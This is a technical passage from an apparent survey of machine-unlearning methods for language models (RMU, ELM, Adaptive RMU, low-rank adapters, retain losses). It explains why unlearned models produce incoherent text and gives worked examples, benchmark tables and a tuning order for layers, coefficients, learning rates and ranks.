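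RMU doesn't reach this extreme. Its target vector in Zephyr-7B usually has a length of 6.5. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's ordinary hidden states on forget text are longer than that from about layer 11 upwards. The later layers can therefore add enough to outweigh the vector, so the proof applies to RMU only by analogy.

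The next step is an inference that none of these papers proves for RMU. Suppose nearly every position in a prompt holds the same vector. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors that it computes from the positions it reads. If those vectors are alike, their average is the same whatever the weights, so attention can't carry information about which words came earlier. The MLP then receives the same input at every position. The next-token distribution would hardly depend on the context, and it would stay much the same as the text grows, as long as newly written tokens also pick up the vector.

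Suppose this fixed distribution gives "the" a probability of 12%, a blank line 10% and a comma 8%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would repeat "the" endlessly. Random sampling would produce a jumble of words, punctuation and blank lines. The same fault in the hidden states could therefore cause either kind of broken text, depending on how the software picks tokens.

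Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, observed this loss of context in models that had collapsed. They measured how much each prompt word contributes to an output by removing the word and recording the change in the output's average log-probability. If deleting "dough" from a question lowers the log-probability of the answer "yeast" from −1 to −4, "dough" contributes 3. In their example of a collapsed model, no word in the prompt supported the output, and the model wrote nonsense, such as a row of dots, whatever the question. They blame forget losses that penalise every token of a forget text, including common words such as "when" and "did". However, this kind of collapse typically follows overly strong unlearning, and RMU was less prone to it than other methods in their tests.

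Repetition may also arise because steering suppresses the continuations that would normally be most probable. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the model can then produce repetitive sequences instead. The paper attributes poor fluency in general to hidden states whose length or direction has drifted from what the model learned to decode. One of its remedies is to rescale each steered hidden state to its original length. The next layer normalises its input, so rescaling alone doesn't change what that layer reads. But it makes the later layers' additions larger relative to the hidden state, which probably helps them outweigh the error.

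### The token-confidence argument

Dang, Pham and colleagues argue instead that the model produces nonsense because RMU makes its logits noisy, so it gives low confidence to any token it picks.

Let h be a hidden state at the edited layer, g the computation that all the later layers perform, and W the unembedding matrix, so that the logits are W·g(h). The argument assumes that unlearning has worked well, in the sense that every token of a forget text has the hidden state

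h = c·u + ε

where c·u is RMU's target and ε is a small random error. The entries of ε are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η. The proposition states that the logits for the next token then approximately follow a normal distribution too, with

mean W·g(c·u) and covariance η·W·J·Jᵀ·Wᵀ.

J is the matrix of derivatives of g at the target, which measures how strongly the later layers amplify a small change in their input. The proof has four steps:

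1. By the assumption, the hidden state behind the next prediction is c·u + ε, whatever the earlier tokens were.
2. The logits are therefore W·g(c·u + ε).
3. Because ε is small, g(c·u + ε) is approximately g(c·u) + J·ε.
4. Multiplying a normally distributed vector by a fixed matrix and adding a constant gives another normal distribution, with the mean and covariance above.

This doesn't yet show that the logits are noisy, because that also depends on J. If the errors have a typical size of 0.1 and the later layers double them, the logits vary by about 0.2, which rarely changes the top token. If the later layers amplify the errors fifty times, the logits vary by about 5, which is enough to change the order of the top tokens. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

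They suggest that a larger c could make the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². This part of the argument is weak because RMU draws u once and then keeps it, so the variance of that draw can't make the logits differ from one prompt to the next. Normalisation also reduces the effect of an error of a given size when the common vector is longer. If the error around the fixed target is small, the logits are probably nearly the same for every forget prompt, unless the later layers greatly amplify the error.

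To test their hypothesis, they gave all 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to the original Zephyr-7B and to several RMU versions trained with different values of c. Each model wrote 30 tokens per question by greedy decoding, and they recorded the highest logit at each step, nearly 98,000 per model. These logits were lower on the whole for the RMU models and generally less spread out than the original model's, with a distribution that looked roughly normal.

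The hypothesis predicts the lower values. But if steering mainly added noise, we might expect a wider spread, and the narrower spread fits nearly constant logits better. The highest logit is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. For example, with three candidate tokens, logits of 12, 8 and 8 give the first token a probability of 96%, as do logits of 6, 2 and 2.

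The assumption itself has better support. At larger values of c, the cosine between u and the hidden states was close to 1 for most forget documents. But those documents were the kind of text used in training, and the test questions may not move the hidden states as far. The assumption would also explain why automated attacks that optimise a prompt token by token tend to fail against RMU. If the hidden state stays at the target, changing a token barely affects the output, so the attack has nothing to guide its search.

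Low confidence doesn't have to produce gibberish, though. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) made models less certain by making them unlearn easy science questions, so that they could train a detector of uncertainty. Gradient ascent raised uncertainty more than methods that keep a model close to the original, and with cautious settings and early stopping it didn't destroy the models' overall performance. Something beyond low confidence must therefore contribute to RMU's blank lines and fragments.

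### Cancelling the added vector

More direct evidence comes from looking inside models edited with RMU. duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, a write-up of an undergraduate thesis, builds on an informal study of Zephyr-7B by Arditi and colleagues. They gave the RMU version a few prompts about the removed subjects. The model answered one with the word "The" and a long run of blank lines, and another with fragments like "Some, such as as in U".

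Arditi and colleagues then compared the edited and original models' hidden states at the last token of each prompt. They began to differ sharply in direction at the input to layer 8, where the edited model's hidden states also suddenly became much longer. This input is the output of layer 7, where the forget loss had acted. The edited model seems to add a long vector to the residual stream on these prompts but little on other text. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues similarly describe a scaled random vector as flooding the residual stream with noise that obscures the knowledge.

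When Arditi and colleagues cancelled the added component, the hidden states returned most of the way to normal and the model wrote coherent sentences again. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between long vectors and bad text, because removing the component largely fixed the text. However, they gave only a few examples of the coherent text, and the restored answers still differed from the original model's.

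Test scores recovered less completely than the text's coherence. Cancelling the component closed about 71% of the gap between the original and edited models on the biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. If those shares held for the scores that Li and colleagues published for Zephyr-7B, the model would score roughly 54% on biology, compared with 63.7% before unlearning, and 35% on cybersecurity, compared with 44.0%. The added vector therefore accounts for most of the incoherence but only part of the drop in scores.

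Arditi and colleagues suggest a reason for the remaining gap. Some MLP neurons may have added useful information about the subject until training redirected them to add the long vector. Cancelling that vector would not restore the lost information. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

duahaulaplanh repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Cancelling a single direction there closed 74.2% of the gap on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity. As a control, the study also cancelled a random direction at a right angle to the first. That recovered almost nothing, so the effect belongs to this particular direction and doesn't follow from just any change to the hidden states.

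The same direction worked for both biology and cybersecurity, and directions found separately for each had a cosine above 0.8 at many layers. duahaulaplanh takes this as a sign of one shared mechanism. But two separate draws of RMU's random vector already have a cosine of about 0.75, so the similarity is less surprising than it looks.

duahaulaplanh investigated what triggers the added vector using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. In the original model, the features that contributed most to its direction were generic, such as those for programming or statistical language. After RMU, they included features for infectious diseases and medical imaging. The edited model apparently builds the direction from features it already had for the subject.

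This makes sense given RMU's two losses. The retain loss penalises adding the vector to ordinary text, so the weights have to distinguish forget text from everything else, and the model's existing features for the subject provide a way to do that. It would also help explain why a forget word can disrupt the answer to a harmless question, since the word may activate the same features.

Some broken text seems to have little connection to the question but still depend on the text just written. When asked to compare two groups of bacteria, the edited Gemma model wrote a numbered list that alternated between calling the first group more harmful and calling it less harmful. To continue such a list, the model must use the previous number and the previous claim. The version of ELM that repeated a meaningless word with a rising count also had to use what it had just written.

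The study covers one small model, and another language model labeled which outputs were broken. duahaulaplanh used those labels to train a classifier to predict whether a reply would be broken from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. At the best layer, the classifier scored just above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the hidden state predicts broken replies better than chance, but not reliably. About a quarter of the lost biology score and a third of the lost cybersecurity score remain unexplained.

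### Disturbance that lasts to the final layer

If the long vector garbles the text, a model should write better when its hidden states return to normal length before the final layer. Gandikota and colleagues compared the lengths of hidden states on forget text across the layers of Zephyr-7B. Both RMU and ELM produced abnormal lengths in the early layers. After RMU, the lengths stayed abnormal through the final layer. After ELM, they returned to normal in the middle layers, so the later layers could work with hidden states of ordinary length even though the model's early processing of the subject had changed.

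Gandikota and colleagues hypothesize that this explains the difference in fluency. The table lists the lengths alongside reverse perplexity, their measure of how improbable the text is under a second model. It also includes Representation Noising.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Length of hidden states on forget text | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| original | normal | 6.0 |
| ELM | abnormal in early layers, then normal | 10.9 |
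| RMU | abnormal through to the last layer | 24.8 |
| Representation Noising | almost unchanged | 25.0 |

ELM and RMU fit the hypothesis, but Representation Noising doesn't, because it barely changed the lengths of the hidden states and its text was still as surprising as RMU's. Abnormal length therefore can't be the only cause of poor fluency. A hidden state of normal length may still point in a direction that the later layers can't use.

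It is also unclear whether ELM writes fluently because its hidden states return to normal length. Its training includes a loss that rewards fluent text, so learning to write fluently may have caused the return to normal length. When Gandikota and colleagues left out the fluency loss, ELM's reverse perplexity rose to 29.8, worse than RMU's. If the hidden states of that version also return to normal length in the middle layers, their length can't explain why the full version of ELM writes better.

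## Which layers and weights to change

ELM puts adapters in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, and RMU changes layers 5 to 7. These are nearly the same layers, so the location of the edit doesn't explain why the model writes more fluently after ELM. But RMU can leave the knowledge in place or ruin the model if it edits the wrong layer or uses a target vector of the wrong length for that layer.

### One layer for the loss, three for the weights

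Li and colleagues compute both of RMU's losses from the output of a single layer, ℓ. They train only the MLPs, which they regard as the place where the model stores knowledge, and only in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ.

On Zephyr-7B, ℓ is 7. The hidden state there is a sum:

h(7) = h(4) + a(5) + m(5) + a(6) + m(6) + a(7) + m(7)

Training doesn't update the weights in layers 1 to 4, so h(4) can't change. It changes the MLP outputs m(5), m(6) and m(7), which in turn changes the inputs to attention in layers 6 and 7. h(7) doesn't depend on layer 8 or anything above it, so those layers receive no gradient. Restricting training to weights in these three MLPs saves memory, which helps with larger models. It also leaves most of the network unchanged, and Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

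They searched every layer from the third to the last, with 150, 300 or 500 updates, and chose early layers. The table also includes a harmless example from shirasko's model card *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-golf*, which describes a version of Gemma-2-2B trained with RMU to forget golf.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layer ℓ | Coefficient c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 32 | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
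| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B | 60 | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Gemma-2-2B (golf) | 26 | 8 | 1,000 | 50 |

The chosen layer always lies between a fifth and a third of the way up the model, but the coefficient varies by a factor of more than 150.

Li and colleagues prefer early layers because later layers process hidden states poorly once those states have grown long. Gandikota and colleagues also found that ELM erased more knowledge from early layers than from late ones. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) tested six layers of a 26-layer Gemma model by steering features selected on hazardous cybersecurity text. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell most at layer 3, and the effect shrank with depth. The larger drop alone doesn't make layer 3 the best choice, because an edit that damages the whole model also lowers accuracy on those questions.

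### Why a fixed target length fails in later layers

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation*, Dang and colleagues kept c at 6.5 and ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with the loss applied to one layer at a time, from layer 3 to layer 31. RMU removed knowledge when the loss was applied at layers 3 to 10, but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, hidden states on forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew rapidly towards that length. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training didn't change their length.

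This may seem odd, since squared distance also penalises a hidden state for being too long. A simple calculation suggests an explanation. Suppose the original hidden state g has length n and lies at a right angle to the direction u. Its forget loss starts at n² + c². If the MLPs learn to add the vector c·u to every forget token, the loss falls to n². One shared vector therefore removes this fraction of the loss:

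c² / (n² + c²)

| Length n of the original hidden state | Share of the loss that one shared vector removes (c = 6.5) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 6.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 10% |

To remove the rest, the MLPs would have to cancel g itself, which is much harder because g differs from token to token and contains everything the earlier layers have added. They would also have to do so without affecting retain text much, because the retain weight is 1,200. Training therefore gains a lot from adding the vector at an early layer and little at a late one. This explanation is an inference, but it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the WMDP score barely changed when they set SRMU's target to zero, which trains the model only to shrink its hidden states.

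Even if training added the vector at a late layer, it would have less effect there. With n = 20, the vector is only a third as long as the original hidden state, so normalisation preserves most of the original signal. Dang and colleagues also measured how much a fixed disturbance to a hidden state changes the output of later layers, relative to the size of that output. In the unedited Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, deeper layers were less sensitive to the disturbance.

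They then tried to derive the best c by solving for the value that minimises this relative change. That value is unsuitable because it disturbs the later layers least, and the forget loss is meant to disturb them. Their experiment suggests a more useful rule, that c should exceed the length of the hidden states at the chosen layer.

### Adaptive RMU

The simplest way to follow that rule at every layer is to make c a multiple of the length. Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues introduced, replaces the forget loss with

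F = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − β·n·u‖²

Here n is the length of the forget text's average hidden state in the frozen original model, and β is a fixed multiplier. Substituting c = β·n into the fraction above gives β² / (1 + β²). Because n cancels out, the shared vector removes the same share of the loss at every layer for a given β. That share is 80% when β = 2 and 96% when β = 5.

For a forget text whose average hidden state is (2, −1, 0, 1), the length n is about 2.45, so β = 5 gives a target of length 12.2. At a later layer where the state is ten times as long, the target has length 122. The program can compute these lengths once and store them, so the method needs no more computation than RMU. Someone still has to search for a good β, but that one search replaces a separate search for c at each layer. Dang and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5.

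Averaged over layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by 13.1% more than RMU did and cybersecurity accuracy by 3.6% more. Over layers 11 to 31, the extra reductions were 15.6% and 9.6%. The next table shows layer 7, where RMU's fixed coefficient already worked.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
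| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

The biology score of 23.7% is consistent with guessing, because a guesser's score on 1,273 questions typically varies by about 1.2 points. The extra forgetting comes with a larger drop in MMLU score, 3.1 points instead of 1.3.

This may have little to do with adaptation. At β = 5, the target is longer than 6.5 whenever the hidden states are longer than 1.3, so Adaptive RMU may just have used a larger coefficient. Dang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied c in ordinary RMU. A larger c lowered the WMDP scores faster and further, but it also substantially lowered MMLU.

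They applied Adaptive RMU to three more models. Each cell below gives the WMDP biology score followed by MMLU.

| Layer ℓ | Yi-6B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 54.5 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
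| 9 | 26.2 / 56.8 | 36.0 / 59.6 | 25.7 / 53.0 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Layer 7 works on all three models and layer 31 on none. Between those layers, the results are erratic. On Yi-6B, the method removed almost nothing at layer 8 but worked at layers 7 and 9. On Mistral-7B, MMLU fell to 35.1% at layer 11 but was 54.5% at layer 12. One bad run is therefore weak evidence about whether a layer is suitable, and it makes sense to try the neighbouring layers.

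These figures also help to explain why RMU damaged Mistral-7B so badly in the experiments of Gandikota and colleagues, where it reduced MMLU to 27.1%. Adaptive RMU kept 55.7% at the same layer. Gandikota and colleagues used c = 6.5 throughout and tried three learning rates, presumably 0.000005, 0.0005 and 0.005, although the exponents were printed without minus signs. The run they reported used 0.0005, ten times the rate that Dang and colleagues used, and they tried nothing between 0.000005 and 0.0005. Too high a learning rate is therefore a plausible cause of the damage, although the target lengths also differed.

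### Choosing layers by measurement

Training every layer takes a lot of compute, so some methods first use measurements to choose which layers to train. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) compares the sizes of the forget loss and retain loss gradients at each layer. It ranks a layer highly if the layer responds strongly to the forget loss and changing it interferes little with retained knowledge. Training starts with the top-ranked layers and adds the next ones until the model meets a stopping criterion. The method doesn't recompute the ranking as it adds layers, which is a weakness because a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the weights at which it was computed.

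*KUDA* (2026) instead estimates how much each layer's MLP and attention contribute to recalling the knowledge. Editing layers where the MLP had a large effect balanced forgetting and general ability much better than editing layers where attention did. Editing deeper layers didn't reliably help. The paper also favours consecutive layers over scattered ones, which supports RMU's use of three adjacent layers.

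The best layer also depends on the test. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) used Adaptive RMU in an unlearning competition. Editing middle layers gave a good balance between MMLU and forgetting, but did worse on membership inference, a privacy test of whether someone can tell if a text was in the training data. Editing later layers did so much better on that test that it gave the best overall score. Someone removing private records might reasonably choose a later layer than someone removing a field of science.

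### A different layer for each input

*TULIP* questions whether any single layer suits a whole forget set. Its main experiment uses Llama-3.1-8B and two fine-tuned versions of it. One learned all of TOFU's invented biographies, and the other learned all but the 5% to be forgotten. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position of a prompt from one layer of the first fine-tuned model into the same layer of the second, then let the second finish the computation.

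The second model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers on its own, and all of them with the copied state. The perfect score alone isn't surprising, because a state copied at the final layer needs only normalisation and the unembedding to become a prediction. The layer at which copying begins to work is more informative. It varied widely from token to token, so a fixed layer will be too early for some tokens and too late for others.

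Developers normally don't have a model trained without the forget set, so the method estimates this boundary with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state as if it came from the last layer. The boundary is the earliest layer from which the correct token stays ranked first. Suppose the prompt is "Bread dough rises because of the" and "yeast" ranks first at layer 15, drops at layer 16, and ranks first again from layer 19 onwards. The boundary for this prompt is layer 19, but it can differ for other prompts.

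At that boundary, the forget loss is the squared cosine between the normalised hidden state and the unembedding vector for "yeast". It is zero when the two are at a right angle. Unlike RMU, the method can change every layer up to the boundary, and its retain loss covers all the layers.

In a test that applied the loss at the same layer for every input, forgetting was best near the second-to-last layer. The advice to edit early may not apply here, because RMU disrupts how the model processes a subject, while this loss stops one particular token from being readable. Moving the loss deeper also trained more layers, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. Shifting the loss a few layers before or after each input's own boundary made forgetting worse.

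Per-input layers also seemed to improve RMU. *TULIP* measures forgetting by statistically comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, and a p-value near 1 means the comparison found no difference. RMU's p-value rose from 0.088 to 0.394, while its general usefulness score barely changed, from 0.942 to 0.937. However, these figures come from one run, and p-values vary a lot between runs. Unmodified NPO also reached 0.394 in that run but averaged only 0.24 over three. The complete method averaged 0.89 over three runs, compared with 0.14 for RMU, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

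The WMDP results are harder to interpret. On Zephyr-7B, the new method lowered the biology score to 37.0% and the cybersecurity score to 26.7%, compared with 45.2% and 34.9% for RMU. But the search for RMU's settings covered only layers 20 to 25 and values of c from 2 to 7, and Dang and colleagues had already shown that a fixed c of 6.5 fails in those layers. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how RMU performs at layer 7.

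### Which matrices to train within a layer

An MLP's first matrix turns the hidden state into neuron activations, and its second matrix writes the result back to the residual stream. Many models also have a gating matrix that controls how active each neuron is. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that the first matrices and the gating matrices were the most effective to edit. Changing the second matrices, or the attention matrices that determine which tokens to read, badly damaged general performance and contributed little to unlearning. The paper suggests that only the first and gating matrices can switch a neuron off, and that a neuron is hard to revive through further training once it is off.

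LUNAR, by Shen and colleagues, instead trains only the second matrix of one MLP. It moves the hidden states of forget text towards those of questions the model can't answer. The best choice of matrix may depend on the loss. MUDMAN mainly lowers the probability of the forget text, and switching off neurons that hold facts helps to do that. Training the second matrix is a more direct way to push a hidden state towards a chosen vector, because that matrix writes to the residual stream.

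### How low-rank adapters work

The methods so far limit which weights change. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) limits how they can change. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + s·B·A

The number s is a scaling factor. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 4, then B is 4,096 × 4 and A is 4 × 4,096. Full fine-tuning would train all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers in W₀. The adapter trains 2 × 4 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, 1/512 as many.

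When the matrix receives an input x, a rank-4 adapter first computes A·x, which is four numbers. B then turns these into a change to the matrix's output. The adapter can therefore respond to only four features of its input and change the output in only four directions.

A rank-1 adapter, which changes the output along only one direction, can be enough for an edit like RMU's. Let A = (1, 1, 0, 0), and let B be the example direction u from earlier, the column with entries 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The inputs (2, −1, 0, 1) for "dough" and (−1, 2, 1, 0) for "oven" both give A·x = 1. If "Peru" has the input (1, −1, 0, 2), it gives A·x = 0. With s = 10, the adapter adds (1, 5, 5, 7) to the output for both baking words and nothing for "Peru".

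With s = 1,000, it would add a vector a hundred times as long. Rank limits how many directions the weights change in but not how far they change, so an adapter can still do a lot of damage.

### Do adapters protect the rest of the model?

Gandikota and colleagues compared both kinds of training for ELM on Zephyr-7B.

| Training | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
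| none (original model) | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 |
| full fine-tuning | 25.4 | 27.1 | 45.2 | 3.4 |
| low-rank adapters | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 |

The adapters forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning and kept almost all of the model's general ability. Full fine-tuning may have done more damage because it had no rank limit, or because it changed the model more. The comparison doesn't settle this, since it gives no learning rate or size of weight change for either run. Full fine-tuning also pushed the biology score lower, and we don't know what its MMLU score would have been if training had stopped when the biology score reached 29.7%.

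Keeping the edit low-rank is not enough by itself to prevent damage to the model. When Gandikota and colleagues removed ELM's retain loss, MMLU fell to 23.6% and MT-Bench to 1.2, worse than after full fine-tuning with the loss in place. Their version of Representation Noising also used adapters, at rank 64, and the resulting model's text was as improbable as RMU's.

Neither of two experiments that varied the limit on rank suggests that the lowest rank is the safest for the model. Gandikota and colleagues saw no clear trend with rank, and chose rank 4 partly because higher ranks did no better. *LUNE* (2025), which trains adapters on negative examples, tested ranks from 2 to 32 on four datasets. Higher ranks generally improved both forgetting and general ability, mostly between 2 and 16. However, a higher rank may also have changed the size of the update.

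One experiment hints that the size of the edit matters. Gandikota and colleagues used RMU with adapters to try to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The score on questions about the books fell only from 66.4% to 51.0%, and MMLU fell from 47.0% to 44.2%. The text stayed fluent, with a reverse perplexity of 3.7, compared with 3.6 for the original model. A weak edit would produce this combination of limited forgetting and limited damage.

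Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. They argue that adapters make larger changes to the weights, and that this is an advantage. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to a few allowed values (quantisation), which may erase a small change to a weight but not a large one. Adapters can make larger changes because they tolerate higher learning rates.

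The experiments on Llama-2-7B used gradient ascent and NPO, each with one of two retain losses. One trains the model to predict the retain text, and the other keeps its output probabilities close to the original model's. The table gives scores before rounding, with full fine-tuning first and adapters second in each cell. Both scores measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| Data | Forget loss | Retain loss | Forgotten material (lower is better) | Retained material (higher is better) |
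|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | gradient ascent | predict text | 36.3 / 37.7 | 68.7 / 61.9 |
| Books | gradient ascent | match probabilities | 34.6 / 0.0 | 62.1 / 62.2 |
| Books | NPO | predict text | 33.4 / 36.6 | 60.1 / 59.7 |
| Books | NPO | match probabilities | 31.2 / 26.5 | 60.3 / 41.8 |
| News | gradient ascent | predict text | 57.0 / 52.1 | 49.6 / 47.8 |
| News | gradient ascent | match probabilities | 63.1 / 60.1 | 52.1 / 52.3 |
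| News | NPO | predict text | 52.1 / 59.5 | 48.9 / 48.6 |
| News | NPO | match probabilities | 45.8 / 48.3 | 48.1 / 40.9 |

In the second row, the best case for adapters, they removed all the measured knowledge without reducing what the model retained. But in six of the eight comparisons adapters retained less than full fine-tuning, and in two they lost more than seven points. After rounding to four bits, they retained more than full fine-tuning in five of the eight. Abitante and colleagues didn't measure how large the weight changes were, and they used higher learning rates for adapters than is usual for full fine-tuning, so their results can't separate the effect of rank from that of size either. They do show that adapters don't reliably protect a model.

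*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested four forget losses, including RMU's, with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 8 to 64. In every case, most of the change to the hidden states fell along the directions in which they already varied most. Limiting the rank evidently doesn't steer the edit into a less important part of the hidden state. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), which combined adapters with NPO, left the effect of rank on text quality to future work.

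None of these experiments varies the rank while holding the size of the change constant. A direct test, which would take little compute, is to scale down the weight change D from full fine-tuning and evaluate W₀ + k·D for several values of k between 0 and 1. If one of these scaled-down changes matches the adapters on both WMDP and MMLU, the size of the change explains the adapters' advantage. If MMLU is still lower than with the adapters at the same WMDP score, the limit on rank probably helps.

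### An order for tuning

The layer is best chosen first because it determines how long the hidden states are, and therefore how large the coefficient c must be. The coefficient comes next because no learning rate can compensate for a target that is too short. Rank can wait until last because it has had the least consistent effect. The starting points below come from the experiments above, and some of the warning signs are inferred from them. The retain weight stays constant throughout.

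| Order | Setting | Starting point | Signs of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer ℓ | a fifth to a third of the way up, plus the layers on either side | WMDP hardly falls even though c is several times the length of the hidden states, or MMLU collapses while a neighbouring layer does well |
| 2 | coefficient c | about five times the average length of hidden states on forget text at that layer | too small: those hidden states don't lengthen, and the forget loss stays flat; too large: WMDP is already at chance and MMLU has dropped |
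| 3 | learning rate | 0.00005 when training MLPs directly in a model of about seven billion parameters; about 0.0001 for adapters | too high: MMLU and MT-Bench collapse together; too low: the forget loss is still falling steadily when training ends |
| 4 | rank, if using adapters | 4 to 16 | too low: a higher rank improves both forgetting and MMLU; too high: more memory for no better scores |

MMLU can be low because the coefficient c is too large or because the learning rate is too high. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as many steps shows which is the cause. If MMLU recovers while WMDP stays low, the learning rate was too high. If MMLU stays low, the next step is to reduce c.

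## Matching the original model on retained data

The tuning order above keeps the retain weight constant, but that weight still needs a sensible value, because the forget loss can ruin the whole model without a retain loss. The choice of retain text also matters, because training doesn't directly protect a harmless prompt that resembles nothing in the retain set. A single word from the removed subject in such a prompt can spoil the answer.

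### Two ways to match the original

RMU's retain loss is the squared distance between the edited hidden state h and the original hidden state g at layer ℓ. If that distance were zero for every token of a text, the layers above ℓ would receive their original input. Training doesn't change those layers, so the output would be the same as before. The loss takes little compute because both models only have to run as far as layer ℓ.

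The other common form compares the two models' predictions for the next token. Write p for the original model's probability of a token and q for the edited model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = sum over tokens of p · log(p/q)

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. ELM uses the cross-entropy between the distributions. This differs from the divergence by a quantity that depends only on the original model, so it has the same gradient. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* also tests a third version, the squared difference between log-probabilities.

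Suppose an edit meant to remove a model's knowledge of baking also changes how the model completes "The capital of Peru is". The table groups all other tokens into one.

| Next token | Original probability | Edited probability | Contribution to KL | Squared difference of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 90% | 70% | 0.226 | 0.06 |
| Cusco | 6% | 20% | −0.072 | 1.45 |
| other | 4% | 10% | −0.037 | 0.84 |
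| total | | | 0.117 | 2.35 |

KL divergence weights each token by its original probability, so most of it comes from the drop in the probability of "Lima". The squared difference weights all tokens equally and comes mostly from the two unlikely tokens.

An output loss lets the hidden states change as long as the predictions stay the same. A hidden-state loss penalises even changes that don't affect the predictions, but it takes less memory and time because gradients don't have to pass back through the whole model.

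### What the retain weight does

Some tokens, such as "the" and "and", have almost the same hidden state in forget text and retain text. The edit can't move such a token in one text and leave it alone in the other. If it is equally common in both, its share of RMU's total loss is

‖h − c·u‖² + α‖h − g‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

h = (c·u + α·g) / (1 + α)

The hidden state therefore moves 1/(1 + α) of the way from the original to the target. Li and colleagues used α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, which moves it less than a thousandth of the way. A large weight leaves shared tokens almost unchanged and confines the forgetting to tokens whose hidden states differ between the two sets.

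The retain weights α for different models are hard to compare directly, because the forget loss grows with the square of the coefficient c. A retain state that drifts by a distance x adds αx² to the loss, and a forget state at a distance c from its target adds c². The two terms are equal when x = c/√α, which is 2.9% of the target's length for Zephyr-7B, 5.3% for Yi-34B and 2.5% for Mixtral-8x7B. The three settings therefore allow similar drift relative to the target, although α ranges from 350 to 1,600 and c from 6.5 to 300. The formula also means that doubling c requires quadrupling α to keep the drift on retain text the same.

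The version of ELM that Gandikota and colleagues trained without a retain loss, mentioned earlier, shows what happens at a weight of zero:

| Training | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 |
| no retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 |

On WMDP alone, the version without the retain loss looks like the better one, even though its general ability has collapsed.

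They also varied the retain weight on Llama-3-8B.

| Retain weight | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 61 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 62 |
| 1.5 | 38 | 62 |
| 2.0 | 37 | 62 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first increase in the weight, to 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 gains one point of MMLU but restores six points of hazardous knowledge, and larger weights change almost nothing. It therefore makes sense to start the search with a low weight and stop raising it once MMLU has recovered.

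### General text or neighbouring text?

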